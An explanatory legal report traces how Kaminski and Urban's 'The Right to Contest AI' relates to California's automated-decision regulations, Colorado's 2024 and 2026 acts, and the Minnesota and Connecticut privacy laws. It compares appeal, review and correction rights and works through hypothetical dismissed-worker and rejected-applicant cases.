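# The influence of Jennifer Urban's work on contesting AI decisions on later laws and scholarship

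## What does "The Right to Contest AI" propose?

A right to contest is a person's right to challenge a decision made about them and have it reconsidered. In *The Right to Contest AI* (*Columbia Law Review*, 2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that people in the United States should have this right when artificial intelligence makes an important decision about them, whether the system belongs to a government agency or a private company.

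Kaminski is a professor of law at the University of Colorado and works on privacy, AI and freedom of expression. Urban is a clinical professor of law at the University of California, Berkeley. She contributed to Quintais's collection *From the DMCA to the DSA* (2024), on copyright and online platforms, and one of the article's case studies comes from the same field. She also chaired the board of the California Privacy Protection Agency while it wrote its rules on automated decisions. Kaminski and Urban wrote the article together, and its ideas are as much Kaminski's as Urban's.

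### The case for an individual right

Kaminski and Urban start from decisions that institutions were already handing to software, including university admissions, loans, COVID-19 vaccine distribution, welfare benefits, hiring and firing, and whether to keep someone in prison. These decisions can be inaccurate or discriminatory, and they can be hard to contest because nobody may be able to follow how a machine-learning model reached its result.

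American proposals of the time mostly aimed to check whole systems. Favored tools included algorithmic impact assessments, in which an organization examines the risks of a system it means to use, and audits, in which someone tests how the system performs. An audit may reveal that a lending model refuses too many applicants from one neighborhood, but it doesn't help an applicant whom the model refused because someone else's debts had ended up in the file. Kaminski and Urban want a remedy for that applicant alongside the systemic checks, and argue for it "instead—or really, in addition".

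*The Right to Contest AI* bases its proposal on due process, the American constitutional law on what the government owes people before it takes something away from them. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court sided with John Kelly and other New Yorkers whose welfare payments the city had cut off without a full hearing. A set of slides from Columbia University's computer science department, *contestability and law*, pairs that case with a 1972 federal advisory committee that studied large computer databases and called for a right to correct inaccurate entries. Two parts of the proposal, the hearing and the correction, therefore had American origins about fifty years earlier.

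Much of this is settled law for government decisions. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that the Constitution already requires contestability for a wide range of them. Contestability is the degree to which a decision system lets the people it affects challenge its decisions effectively. A government body must give understandable notice and a chance to object. But the Due Process Clause does not ordinarily bind private parties such as banks, employers and landlords.

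Kaminski and Urban extend the idea of individual due process rights to private companies. They ask whether the reasons theorists usually give for those rights still hold when a machine owned by a private company makes the decision. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025), by researchers from Tübingen, Potsdam and Berlin, cites their article for the view that a right to contest upholds fairness, justice and consistency as well as adding a procedural safeguard. A rejected tenant wants these from a private landlord's screening software as much as from a housing authority.

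"The Right to Contest AI" reaches a more cautious conclusion than its title suggests. Kaminski and Urban "find merit in the possibility" of such a right, including against private decisions, but acknowledge obstacles. People tend to trust machine output too much (automation bias), and a reviewer who does so will lean against the challenger. Companies adopt automated decisions partly to save money, and Kaminski and Urban leave open how much companies would still save with a serious appeals process. They also warn that no meaningful challenge is possible if notice and transparency are poor.

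### Rules, standards and the four archetypes

A right to contest, stated without further detail, leaves open almost everything about how it works, including who hears the challenge, how fast, and what counts as winning. A court hearing is a poor model for a company that handles millions of complaints, and Kaminski and Urban found little theory about dispute processes that private firms run at that speed and scale. They offer four "contestation archetypes", models of a right to contest that differ along two axes.

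The first axis runs from rules to standards. With a contestation rule, legislators or regulators set the details in advance, including a notice requirement, deadlines for the complaint and the reply, and the form that a complaint must take. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* quotes the article as saying that a contestation standard "merely states that there is a right to contest" and leaves the procedure to future decision-makers, "private or public". These may include the company whose decision is in dispute.

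The other axis separates procedural from substantive contestation. Procedural contestation gives a person a way to object without tying the objection to any particular entitlement. Substantive contestation also establishes in law something the person is entitled to, and a challenger who shows a breach of that entitlement should win.

Kaminski and Urban illustrate the archetypes with four existing processes. Applied to those processes, the definitions give this grid:

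| | Emphasis on procedure | Substantive right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Rule** | US copyright notice-and-takedown | Credit card disputes under the Fair Credit Billing Act |
| **Standard** | The GDPR's right to contest | The EU right to be forgotten |

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. When an exception applies, the organization must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. According to Svetlichnaya (2025), in *Approaches adopted to the "right to contest" AI decisions*, the official European guidelines treat these three as baseline protections.

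It is much less clear what contesting adds to the other two, which is the problem with a bare standard. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, insisted that the right could not be reduced to human intervention or a general objection to the outcome. A year later, Kaminski and Urban complained that regulators had still given no meaningful guidance on what the right was or how to implement it.

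Notice-and-takedown, part of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, is at the opposite end of the first axis. A copyright holder notifies a website that a user's upload infringes, and the website removes the upload to protect itself from liability. The user may send a counter-notice, and the website then restores the material after ten to fourteen business days unless the copyright holder goes to court. The statute sets all the steps and deadlines, and the website never has to work out who is right.

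A detailed procedure can still give people little protection. A Verfassungsblog piece (2024) compares the copyright scheme with the EU's newer Digital Services Act. The EU law requires platforms to explain removals and run a complaints process that includes human review, while the American statute requires neither.

The Fair Credit Billing Act also sets deadlines. A cardholder has sixty days to dispute a charge in writing, and the card issuer must acknowledge the letter within thirty days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles. The act counts as substantive because it defines a billing error, which includes, for example, a charge for goods that never arrived, so the cardholder knows in advance what would win the dispute. The procedure matters too. Law360's *Unpacking the Increasingly Popular Fair Credit Billing Act* (2024) attributes the act's appeal to plaintiffs to its focus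 on how the creditor reviews a dispute.

The right to be forgotten gives people in the EU a substantive claim. They can ask a search engine to drop certain results about them, for instance because the information is out of date and no longer relevant. But the outcome depends on weighing the person's privacy against the public's interest in the information, which the search engine initially does itself, with few fixed steps to follow.

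The two American examples probably support the article's argument about private companies better than the theory does. Congress required private firms to handle challenges on a timetable in the billing act of 1974 and the copyright act of 1998, long before anyone proposed the same for AI.

### What an effective right needs

The researchers behind *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* also cite Kaminski and Urban for a set of things that a contestation process should include. It makes a usable checklist for later laws:

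- meaningful notice of the decision;
- an explanation of it;
- an opportunity for human review;
- a process for correcting an unjust or mistaken outcome.

The first two items are there to support the others. People can't challenge a decision they don't know about, and Kaminski and Urban think it is pointless to challenge one that hasn't been explained.

A law can satisfy all four on paper and still deliver little, most likely in how it handles human review. In August 2021 the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, commented on a draft consumer credit directive. It wanted anyone who reviews an automated credit assessment to have the authority and the capability to change it. Svetlichnaya objects that the supervisor defined neither term. A reviewer who may overrule the software but lacks the time or information to do so would arguably meet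 this standard.

The two axes also distinguish statutes by whether they set the steps and deadlines for a challenge or leave them to the business, and by whether they give the challenger grounds for contesting a decision or only a hearing.

Very little in the checklist is unique to Kaminski and Urban. Eight months before their article, Lyons and colleagues (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, drew on public submissions about AI policy to describe a contestation process with nearly the same parts: notice of the decision, notice that the person can contest it, an explanation, a channel for the challenge and a review. Their account was also broader. Some submissions said that many people lack the means to contest anything, and asked that lawyers, government bodies and other groups be able to do it for them. Others wanted people to be able to challenge a system's design and training data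 as well as a single result.

### Earlier rights, and what counts as influence

Kaminski and Urban use part of their introduction to survey places that already had a right to contest AI decisions or were considering one. They begin with the GDPR, then turn to the Council of Europe, a human rights organization with a wider membership than the EU. The Council's amended data protection treaty, Convention 108, entitles people not to be subject to a significant decision by automated processing alone "without having his or her views taken into consideration". When the article appeared, forty countries had signed the amended treaty and twelve had ratified it.

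The same organization adopted recommendations on algorithmic systems in 2020 that already contained most of the checklist. According to Svetlichnaya, they call for an opportunity to be heard, a thorough review and the possibility of a non-automated decision, all affordable and impossible to waive.

Outside Europe, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, adopted principles in 2019 under which people harmed by an AI system should get enough information to challenge its output. Brazil's 2018 data protection law lets people request a review of automated decisions. Canada's privacy commissioner recommended a right to contest in November 2020, and Quebec had a pending bill with a limited version of that right.

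Scholars had also written about contesting AI decisions before Kaminski and Urban's article. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) took the GDPR's right as given and designed a procedure for checking automated decisions against the rules that apply to them. *Shaping Our Tools* (2020) argued that designers should build systems people can question and challenge. Kaminski and Urban did not claim to have originated the idea. They described their article as the first to examine the right and its content at length, and the first to analyze the GDPR's version in depth for an American audience. The first claim seems slightly overstated given Sarra's article of the year before. The second is easier to accept, as is the originality of the archetypes.

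Given this history, similar content is weak evidence of influence when there is no record that one text drew on the other. If a state legislature gave rejected job applicants a notice, a reason and an appeal to a human being, its drafters could have found all three in the article, the Council of Europe's recommendations, the GDPR or older American due process law, and the statute might read the same in every case. The number of possible models has kept growing. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed some form of human review for important AI decisions. A match on something distinctive, such as the two-axis grid, would be stronger evidence than a match on human review.

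The GDPR is a likelier source than the OECD's principles for the right to request review in Brazil's legislation. Brazil enacted its law in August 2018, before the OECD adopted the principles in May 2019, and the law follows the GDPR in many respects. Svetlichnaya writes that the OECD's principles influenced Brazil to include the right, but gives the GDPR as the source elsewhere in the same article.

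Documenting influence requires a citation, testimony, a drafting record or a participant's own statement that links the work to a later law or piece of scholarship. An author's seat on a regulator's board creates an opportunity for influence, and perhaps makes it more likely, but does not show that it occurred.

Svetlichnaya cites Kaminski and Urban several times, mainly for their survey of what European and international bodies had already done rather than for their own proposal. Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, cite the article for the individual right to contest and then propose a version that whole groups could use. This is a documented extension of the idea, though Kaminski co-wrote both works.

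## Did the article shape California's rules on automated decisions?

California's rules let some people appeal an automated decision to a human, which is part of what Kaminski and Urban proposed, and Urban chaired the agency board that adopted the rules. There is little other evidence that the article influenced them. The agency did not list the article among the documents it relied on, and it justified the appeal by saying it would give businesses clarity and flexibility.

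### What the rules require

In November 2020, California voters approved an initiative that amended the state's consumer privacy act and created the California Privacy Protection Agency. According to the agency's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024), the amended act directs it to write regulations on 22 topics, including people's rights to opt out of automated decision-making technology (ADMT) and to get information about how a business uses it. The act covered both rights a year before *The Right to Contest AI* came out, but it did not include a right to appeal, so if the article influenced the regulations, it most likely did so there.

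The California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025) is dated September 22, 2025. The rules took effect on January 1, 2026, but businesses have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the part on automated decision-making technology (ADMT).

The final text, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), defines automated decision-making technology as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. A decision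 therefore still counts as automated if a manager approves whatever the software recommends without looking further.

The requirements apply when a business uses automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) for a significant decision, one that provides or denies financial services, housing, education, work or pay, or health care. The rules exclude government bodies and many nonprofits, which the article's proposal would cover.

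Before using ADMT in this way, a business must give people a notice that explains the specific purpose, how the system works, what kinds of personal information affect its output, and how people can use their rights. It must also let people opt out, with some exceptions, and say how it will make the decision for those who do.

A person gets access later, and only on request. The business must then explain the system's logic well enough for the person to understand how the system processed their information and produced its output. The business must also describe the outcome and the output's role in it. It can withhold trade secrets, so some explanations may contain little detail.

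### An appeal in place of the opt-out

Section 7221(b)(1) contains the human appeal exception. A business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal the decision to a human reviewer who can overturn it. The reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output of the system that made the decision;
- analyze that output and any other information relevant to changing the decision;
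- consider whatever the person sends in support of the appeal;
- have the authority to change the decision.

The business must explain how to appeal and make the process easy, with minimal steps. It must confirm receipt within ten business days and respond within 45 calendar days, or within 90 if it explains the delay.

This is more precise than what the European Data Protection Supervisor asked for in 2021. But section 7221 sets no standard for when an appeal should succeed, and it doesn't require the reviewer to be independent of the people who run the system or to give reasons for denying an appeal. In Kaminski and Urban's grid, the exception is a rule that emphasizes procedure, like copyright notice-and-takedown.

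The appeal is also optional for a business, which can offer the opt-out instead. The regulations' opening definitions include a "right to access ADMT" and a "right to opt-out of ADMT", but only a "request to appeal ADMT".

Some legal summaries miss that the appeal is an alternative to the opt-out. Joglekar, Mushahwar and Wagner (2025), in *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope*, told their law firm's clients that consumers must have the opportunity to appeal. A summary in the National Law Review has a section headed "Opt-Out and Appeal Rights". Another summary in the same publication gets this point right but lists an exception for security and fraud prevention that the agency had deleted.

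Many businesses will probably offer an appeal rather than an opt-out. To honor opt-outs, a company needs a second way of making the decision for everyone who asks, including people the software would have approved. An appeal requires a human reviewer only for people who challenge an unfavorable decision. The reviewer's qualifications are also almost the same as the test for human involvement, so if the same person had done the same work before the decision, it wouldn't have counted as automated.

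### A dismissed employee and a rejected applicant

A warehouse employer might use software to track attendance and dismiss people who miss too many shifts. If a faulty badge reader marks a worker absent on three days when she was at work, the system could dismiss her without a manager's involvement. Termination is a significant decision, and the special exceptions for hiring and for assigning work don't cover it, so her employer must offer either the opt-out or the appeal.

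If the employer chose the appeal, she can send the reviewer her payslips and messages from her supervisor, and the reviewer has to consider them and can reverse the dismissal. The rules don't suspend the dismissal during the appeal, so she may be out of work for up to 90 days before she gets an answer. She can also ask how the system reached its result, but the employer has up to 90 days to respond to that too. If she waits for the explanation before appealing, the whole process could take 180 days.

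She is worse off if her employer chose to offer the opt-out, which is mainly useful before a decision. If she opts out afterwards, the employer must stop processing her information with that system within 15 business days, but Section 7221 doesn't expressly require the employer to make the decision again.

In either case, the privacy act itself gives her a separate right to correct inaccurate personal information. The employer must consider her documents, but it may refuse the correction if it finds that the attendance record is more likely than not accurate. If it agrees with her, it must correct the record and keep it correct. The correction rules don't require the employer to revisit a dismissal based on the old record, though the corrected record would be strong evidence in an appeal.

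Another warehouse might turn down a job applicant because a data broker supplied its screening software with a similar false record. Under the hiring exception in section 7221(b)(2), the employer can refuse her both an opt-out and an appeal if it uses the software solely to assess her ability to do the job, and if the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. She could argue that software running on false records doesn't work, but the rules don't specify how many mistakes would disqualify an employer from the exception.

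The applicant keeps her rights to notice, access and correction. Correction may be easier for her than for the dismissed employee. When a business didn't create a record and has no documents to support it, the person's word may be enough to show that the record is wrong. The business must also name its source or tell the source about the error. But nobody has to reconsider her application, and the job has probably gone to someone else by the time the record is corrected.

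### From the 2024 draft to the final text

The agency's formal proposal, published on November 22, 2024, already included the human appeal exception. After two hearings and an extended comment period, the agency released a much-reduced version on May 9, 2025. The board adopted that version on July 24 with no further substantive changes.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) had a far broader definition of ADMT, which included technology that merely helped a person decide, if it did so substantially. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains what changed between the two versions. These are the changes that matter most for contesting a decision:

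| | November 2024 draft | Final text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **ADMT** | Executes a decision, or replaces or substantially facilitates human decision-making | Replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making |
| **Decisions covered** | Included insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods and services | Those three removed |
| **Other uses covered** | Extensive profiling and the training of ADMT | None |
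| **Hiring exception** | Business must evaluate the system and adopt accuracy and nondiscrimination safeguards | System must work and not unlawfully discriminate |
| **Human reviewer** | "Qualified", with authority to overturn the decision | Knowledge and duties spelled out as well |
| **Notice after an adverse decision** | Within 15 business days, with instructions for any appeal | None |

The last change affects the dismissed warehouse worker. Under the draft, her employer would have had to tell her soon after the dismissal that it had used ADMT, that she could ask for an explanation, and how to appeal if an appeal was available. When the agency proposed this notice, it gave the example of someone who loses a job two years after receiving the notice about ADMT. It then dropped the requirement so that businesses would send fewer notices, reasoning that people would still get the earlier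 one. That reasoning doesn't address the agency's own example, because a worker who has forgotten a notice from her first week may never find out that she can appeal.

The revision described the appeal in more detail but cut back most of the rules around it. The agency said it wanted to stop businesses from using the exception for higher-risk systems without adequate human review.

The narrower definition greatly reduced the number of businesses affected. The agency estimated that the ADMT rules would cover 5,233 firms, or 10% of the businesses subject to its regulations. It based this estimate on its own knowledge and expertise rather than a survey. Its cost estimate for the whole package, which also covers cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, fell from $9.7 billion over ten years to $4.8 billion. The ADMT rules account for about $448 million of the lower figure, or roughly $86,000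 per covered firm over the decade.

Businesses had objected to the cost of the rules and the agency's authority to make them. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber 2025) argued in February that voters had given the agency a mandate to protect consumer privacy, not to regulate AI more broadly. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B* summarizes a comment, made after the May cuts, that the key definitions were still overly broad, had no meaningful connection to privacy, and created needless compliance risks. The agency replied that the definitions were within its authority, but it made some concessions on wording. *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations* (2025), by the law firm Foley, lists the removal of references to artificial intelligence among the main changes and says that Governor Gavin Newsom was among those who gave feedback.

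The narrower definition is obviously weak because each business judges for itself whether its managers are really involved. If an employer says that a manager reviewed the attendance score, understood it and was free to ignore it, the decision doesn't count as automated, and the employee loses the notice, the explanation and any appeal. She might have no reason to suspect that software played a part.

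Urban, too, voiced concern in May 2025 that the cuts had taken the draft "to the bone". The remark suggests that she would have liked stronger rules, but it doesn't connect any of the surviving provisions to her article.

### The evidence for influence

The agency wrote on page 87 of its initial statement that the appeal was meant to offer businesses "clarity and guidance" on building human review into their use of ADMT and to give them "flexibility regarding how to address consumers' concerns". It repeated both reasons in its final statement. Neither relies on due process, the basis of Kaminski and Urban's argument.

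But this isn't strong evidence against influence. A California agency has to show that each provision of a new regulation is necessary, and this agency justified many of them in much the same words about clarity and flexibility. Someone who took the idea of an appeal from a law review article might have justified it that way too.

*The Right to Contest AI* isn't on the agency's list of documents it relied on. The list does include Kaminski's *Understanding Transparency in Algorithmic Accountability*, a 2020 chapter in a handbook on the law of algorithms, but that chapter is about transparency and Urban did not co-write it. The agency probably relied on it for the access rules, which it defends partly by referring to academic work on explaining automated systems.

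The agency cited law review articles, including several on privacy harms. Staff may have preferred not to cite their own chair in support of the rules, but that is only a guess.

The list includes other possible models for the appeal, such as Article 22 of the GDPR, the official European guidelines on automated decisions, the OECD's AI principles, and Colorado's 2024 AI act, which had its own right to appeal. The agency doesn't say that it took the appeal from any of these, but each has a better documented connection to the rulemaking than the article does.

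The content of the rules is also weak evidence of influence. All four items on the article's checklist appear in some form, but they weren't unique to the article. The rules show no visible sign of the two-axis grid or the archetypes, and the ADMT provisions use the word "appeal", never "contest". They also depart from the article on its central point by letting the business choose whether to offer an appeal.

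By contrast, the influence of public comments on the rules is documented. The agency says it narrowed the definition of ADMT in response to comments requesting this. Those commenters have a much better claim than the article to have shaped the final text.

The form that sent the rules to the California Office of Administrative Law identifies Urban as the signatory and chairperson. The signature certifies that the attached copy is true and correct, and that the signatory heads the agency or acts for its head. It does not show who drafted the appeal. The vote to adopt the rules was unanimous, so no single member's vote decided it.

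The list of documents doesn't include everything that influenced the staff and the board. The agency added more materials to the file in May 2025. The original list also includes several volumes of public comments, stakeholder sessions, and six board meetings between February 2023 and July 2024. If Urban or a staff member connected the appeal to the article at one of those meetings, that would count as documented influence.

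## What appeal and correction rights have Colorado and other states enacted?

Colorado has passed two laws to let people challenge decisions AI helped make about them. The first, Senate Bill 24-205 of 2024, would have provided an appeal, but lawmakers voted in May 2026 to repeal and replace it before it took effect. The replacement is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and provides for human review to the extent commercially reasonable. Minnesota and Connecticut have included related rights in their general privacy laws.

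### The 2024 appeal and the attempt to narrow it

The 2024 act applied to AI systems that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. "Consequential decision" is Colorado's counterpart to California's "significant decision", and it covers jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care, among other things. When such a decision went against someone, the business had to provide:

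- a statement of the principal reasons, including how far the system contributed, what type of data it used and where the data came from;
- an opportunity to correct any incorrect personal data the system had processed;
- an opportunity to appeal, with human review if technically feasible.

A business could withhold an appeal only if offering one wasn't in the person's best interest, for instance because a delay might endanger their life. The act didn't specify who would hear the appeal, how long it could take or on what grounds it would succeed. In Kaminski and Urban's grid, this appeal right is a standard that emphasizes procedure, like the GDPR's right to contest.

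The act also required businesses to assess the impact of their systems, run a risk management program and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Kaminski and Urban wanted an individual right alongside such systemic checks, so the 2024 act probably came closest to their overall design among these states' laws.

In 2025 a Colorado General Assembly bill, *Concerning consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems*, proposed to take the right to appeal away from two large groups of people. One group faced "competitive" decisions, in which a favorable decision for someone else necessarily means an unfavorable one for them, such as when a job has no openings left. The other faced "time-limited" decisions about a good, service or opportunity whose end date was set before the decision process began. These exceptions would have excluded many of the people whom screening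 software rejects, though they make some sense because an appeal can't easily reopen a job that someone else has started.

The bill would also have allowed an appeal only if the decision rested on incorrect personal data, or on unlawful information or inferences. That would have moved it toward the substantive side of the grid, because a challenger would have known what to prove. Someone whose data was accurate could not have appealed a decision just because the model was badly designed. Employers recruiting outside candidates could have avoided both correction and appeal on certain conditions, as could businesses with fewer than 500 employees in the first phase.

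The bill failed, but the 2024 act's start date moved from February 1 to June 30, 2026. By then Governor Jared Polis had a working group drafting a substitute, the Colorado AI Policy Working Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026). Boudjalis's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act* describes the change as a shift from prescriptive governance to disclosure and transparency.

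### What the 2026 law provides

Polis signed the replacement, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, on May 14, 2026. It applies when ADMT output "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome.

A business must give notice before it uses ADMT in this way, though a prominent public posting is enough. If the outcome is adverse, the business has 30 days to send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role in it. The disclosure must also explain the person's rights and how to get more information, including the system's name and developer and the types and sources of data it used.

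The person can then ask for instructions on obtaining and correcting the data, and for "meaningful human review" and reconsideration. The act defines this as review by someone the business designates, who has authority to approve, modify or override the decision and who:

- considers relevant, available primary evidence;
- is trained to conduct the review;
- does not default to the system's output;
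- has enough information to understand the output's intended use, material limitations, categories of inputs and principal factors.

The third requirement directly addresses automation bias, one of Kaminski and Urban's main worries about human reviewers. It will be hard to enforce because when a reviewer agrees with the software nine times out of ten, the reviewer may be deferring to it or the software may usually be right.

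The right to correction covers factual errors but not opinions, predictions, scores or "protected evaluations". A tenant can correct a record of a missed payment, for example, but can't demand a different risk score. Correcting the record achieves little if the score calculated from it doesn't change, so people must rely largely on reconsideration.

The act doesn't define "commercially reasonable". The Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, describes a right to request meaningful human review without mentioning that condition, as does a passage in the Colorado Senate Democrats' press release, *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Someone relying on either would expect a stronger right than the act provides.

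Most health care organizations subject to the federal health privacy law do not have to provide these rights except in employment decisions. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. Schools can use their existing procedures for student records.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act, which creates no new right to sue. Before taking action, the attorney general must give the business 60 days to fix a curable violation, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. This requirement expires in 2030. For the first budget year, the legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement the act, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee. The department can also use its existing staff, but the figure doesn't suggest that lawmakers expected much individual casework.

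### The two laws against the article's checklist

The two Colorado laws cover all four items on Kaminski and Urban's checklist, in different ways:

| | 2024 act | 2026 act | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Notice before the decision** | Direct to the person | Public posting is enough | Weakened |
| **Notice after an adverse decision** | Required, with no fixed deadline | Required within 30 days | Strengthened |
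| **Explanation** | Principal reasons and the system's contribution | The system's role, with no express duty to give reasons | Weakened |
| **Human review** | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable, with a definition of adequate review | Clearer, but open to refusal on cost |
| **Correcting the outcome** | Appeal, unless against the person's interest | Reconsideration, to the extent commercially reasonable | Weakened |

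Commercial reasonableness is a broader limit than technical feasibility. Under the 2024 act, technical feasibility limited only the human part of an appeal, and a person can almost always read a file. Commercial reasonableness limits the whole opportunity for review and reconsideration, and many feasible reviews may be expensive.

Colorado's 2026 act keeps a version of the individual right but removes most of the systemic checks, which is the biggest loss. It drops the impact assessments, the risk management program and the duty of reasonable care.

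### The attorney general's rules and xAI's lawsuit

The act requires the attorney general to adopt rules on the disclosures and the individual rights by January 1, 2027. The first formal draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), came out on August 11. It would bring the statute's loose standard much closer to a contestation rule.

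The Colorado draft would again require a business to give the principal reasons for a decision, and would require those reasons to be specific. Whenever feasible, the reviewer would be someone who did not make the original decision and does not report to the person who did. ADMT could not assist in the review. The business would have to confirm a request within 10 days, finish the review within 45, and give reasons that respond to the person's evidence. California's human appeal exception does not require an independent reviewer or reasons for a denial.

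The draft lists seven factors for deciding whether review is commercially reasonable, including the harm to the person, the size of the business, the cost of the review and whether the outcome is reversible. The business has the burden of proof. If the harm is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, the draft presumes that review is reasonable. In its example, a tenant loses a lease because the software counted rental violations that an investigation had cleared them of. The reviewer would have to consider the tenant's evidence unless the landlord could show that doing so was technically or financially impossible, or couldn't change the result.

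In another, less generous example, a store's software refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the cutoff, and confirms the refusal without looking at the underlying evidence. This fits poorly with the statute, which requires a reviewer to consider relevant, available primary evidence. It also comes close to letting a business answer a complaint about a decision by showing that its software worked as intended.

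How much human involvement takes a decision outside the law is also in dispute. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two tests for whether an output materially influenced a decision. The stricter test would exempt a business only if the output had a trifling, trivial or incidental effect. The other would let a business argue that independent factors played a significantly larger role. Both presume influence when a decision-maker saw an output about the person and made a decision consistent with it.

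The attorney general issued a revised draft on October 6. It adopted the second test but kept the presumption, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that the presumption would still apply when a trained reviewer independently agrees with the software. The objection is fair, but the business could rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review.

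Crenshaw is less persuasive in arguing that the rules on human review remain more prescriptive than the statute. The statute requires a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, who must also consider primary evidence, have enough information about the output and not default to it. Crenshaw describes it as requiring only the training and authority.

Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that business groups at the October 26 public hearing asked for changes and objected to the short time for compliance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules. Crenshaw quotes the attorney general's office as planning to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. Those might not include a business's refusal to review a single decision.

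Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to challenge the 2024 act. Mills wrote in October that enforcement was suspended, but does not make clear whether the suspension also covers the 2026 act. The suspension matters for the 2024 act because that act's start date was June 30, and most of the 2026 act, including the repeal, takes effect six months later. The 2024 act's duties might formally have applied in between. However, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the 2024 act as "never implemented".

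### The dismissed employee in Colorado

In the California example, a warehouse worker was dismissed because a faulty badge reader marked her absent on three days. Her position would be different in Colorado if she lost her job after January 1, 2027, because the 2026 act expressly covers employees and a dismissal is an adverse outcome.

In Colorado, she would probably be covered even if a manager had approved the dismissal, unless the employer could show that the output didn't materially influence the decision. But Colorado's act excludes databases, so she might have no rights under it if the manager only looked up her attendance log and no software scored or flagged her. In California, a manager's genuine involvement would take the case outside the rules.

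Her employer has 30 days to tell her what part the software played. She can then obtain the attendance data and ask the employer to correct the three absences, which are facts rather than opinions or scores. If the software had also rated her "unreliable", she couldn't demand that the employer correct the rating. Under the August draft, though, reconsideration means repeating the decision process with the corrected data, and the employer must send her the result.

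She can also ask for human review and submit her payslips and her supervisor's messages. The employer might reply that a review isn't commercially reasonable. That argument would be weak, since checking three shifts costs little and she stands to lose her income. The presumption would help her if a job counts as a "basic human need", but that's less clear.

If she requested the correction and the review as soon as the disclosure arrived, the draft deadlines would give her an answer within 75 days of the dismissal. Waiting for the correction before requesting the review could extend that to 120 days. The draft would require the employer to suspend the dismissal in the meantime "where possible", but she might already have been out of work for a month by the time she learned of her rights. California doesn't require a suspension.

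If the employer ignored her, she couldn't sue under the act, though she could still bring other claims, such as one for discrimination. She could also complain to the attorney general, but the office might not take up her case.

The rejected applicant from the same example gains more from Colorado's law, which has no equivalent of California's hiring exception. She can ask for correction and review even if the software worked well in general. But once the employer has filled the job, it could argue that a review would be pointless or commercially unreasonable. She may then end up in much the same position as she would have under the 2025 bill.

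Zweifel-Keegan writes that California "goes farther" by requiring an opt-out or a human appeal. This is true in that a business there can't refuse both just because of the cost. Colorado's law is probably better for these two people if the final rules keep most of the August draft.

### Minnesota and Connecticut

Minnesota's Consumer Data Privacy Act, in force since July 2025, gives people a right to "question" the result of profiling that contributed to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. They can learn the reason for the result and review the data behind it. Where feasible, the business must also tell them what they could have done to get a different decision, and what they could do in future. If the data was inaccurate, they can have it corrected and the decision reevaluated. The act links correction to the outcome more closely than California does, but it doesn't require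 a human to reevaluate the decision. It also excludes people acting in an employment context, so the dismissed worker couldn't use it.

Connecticut amended its privacy act in 2025, effective July 2026, to add a similar right to question a profiling result, learn the reason and review the data, if feasible. The right to correct the data and have the decision reevaluated applies only to housing decisions, so a rejected tenant can use it but a rejected borrower cannot. The definition of a consumer again excludes employees. Mills reports that a separate Connecticut law has required employers since October 2026 to disclose in mass layoff notices whether the layoffs involved AI. This disclosure doesn't give workers a way to challenge the decision.

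### Where Colorado's provisions may have come from

Kaminski teaches in Colorado, so she had an opportunity to influence its laws. Neither the signed 2026 act nor the attorney general's explanation of the August draft (Colorado Department of Law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules*, 2026) cites her article with Urban or any other scholarship. The act uses the terms "review" and "reconsideration" rather than contestation, and it does not use the article's archetypes.

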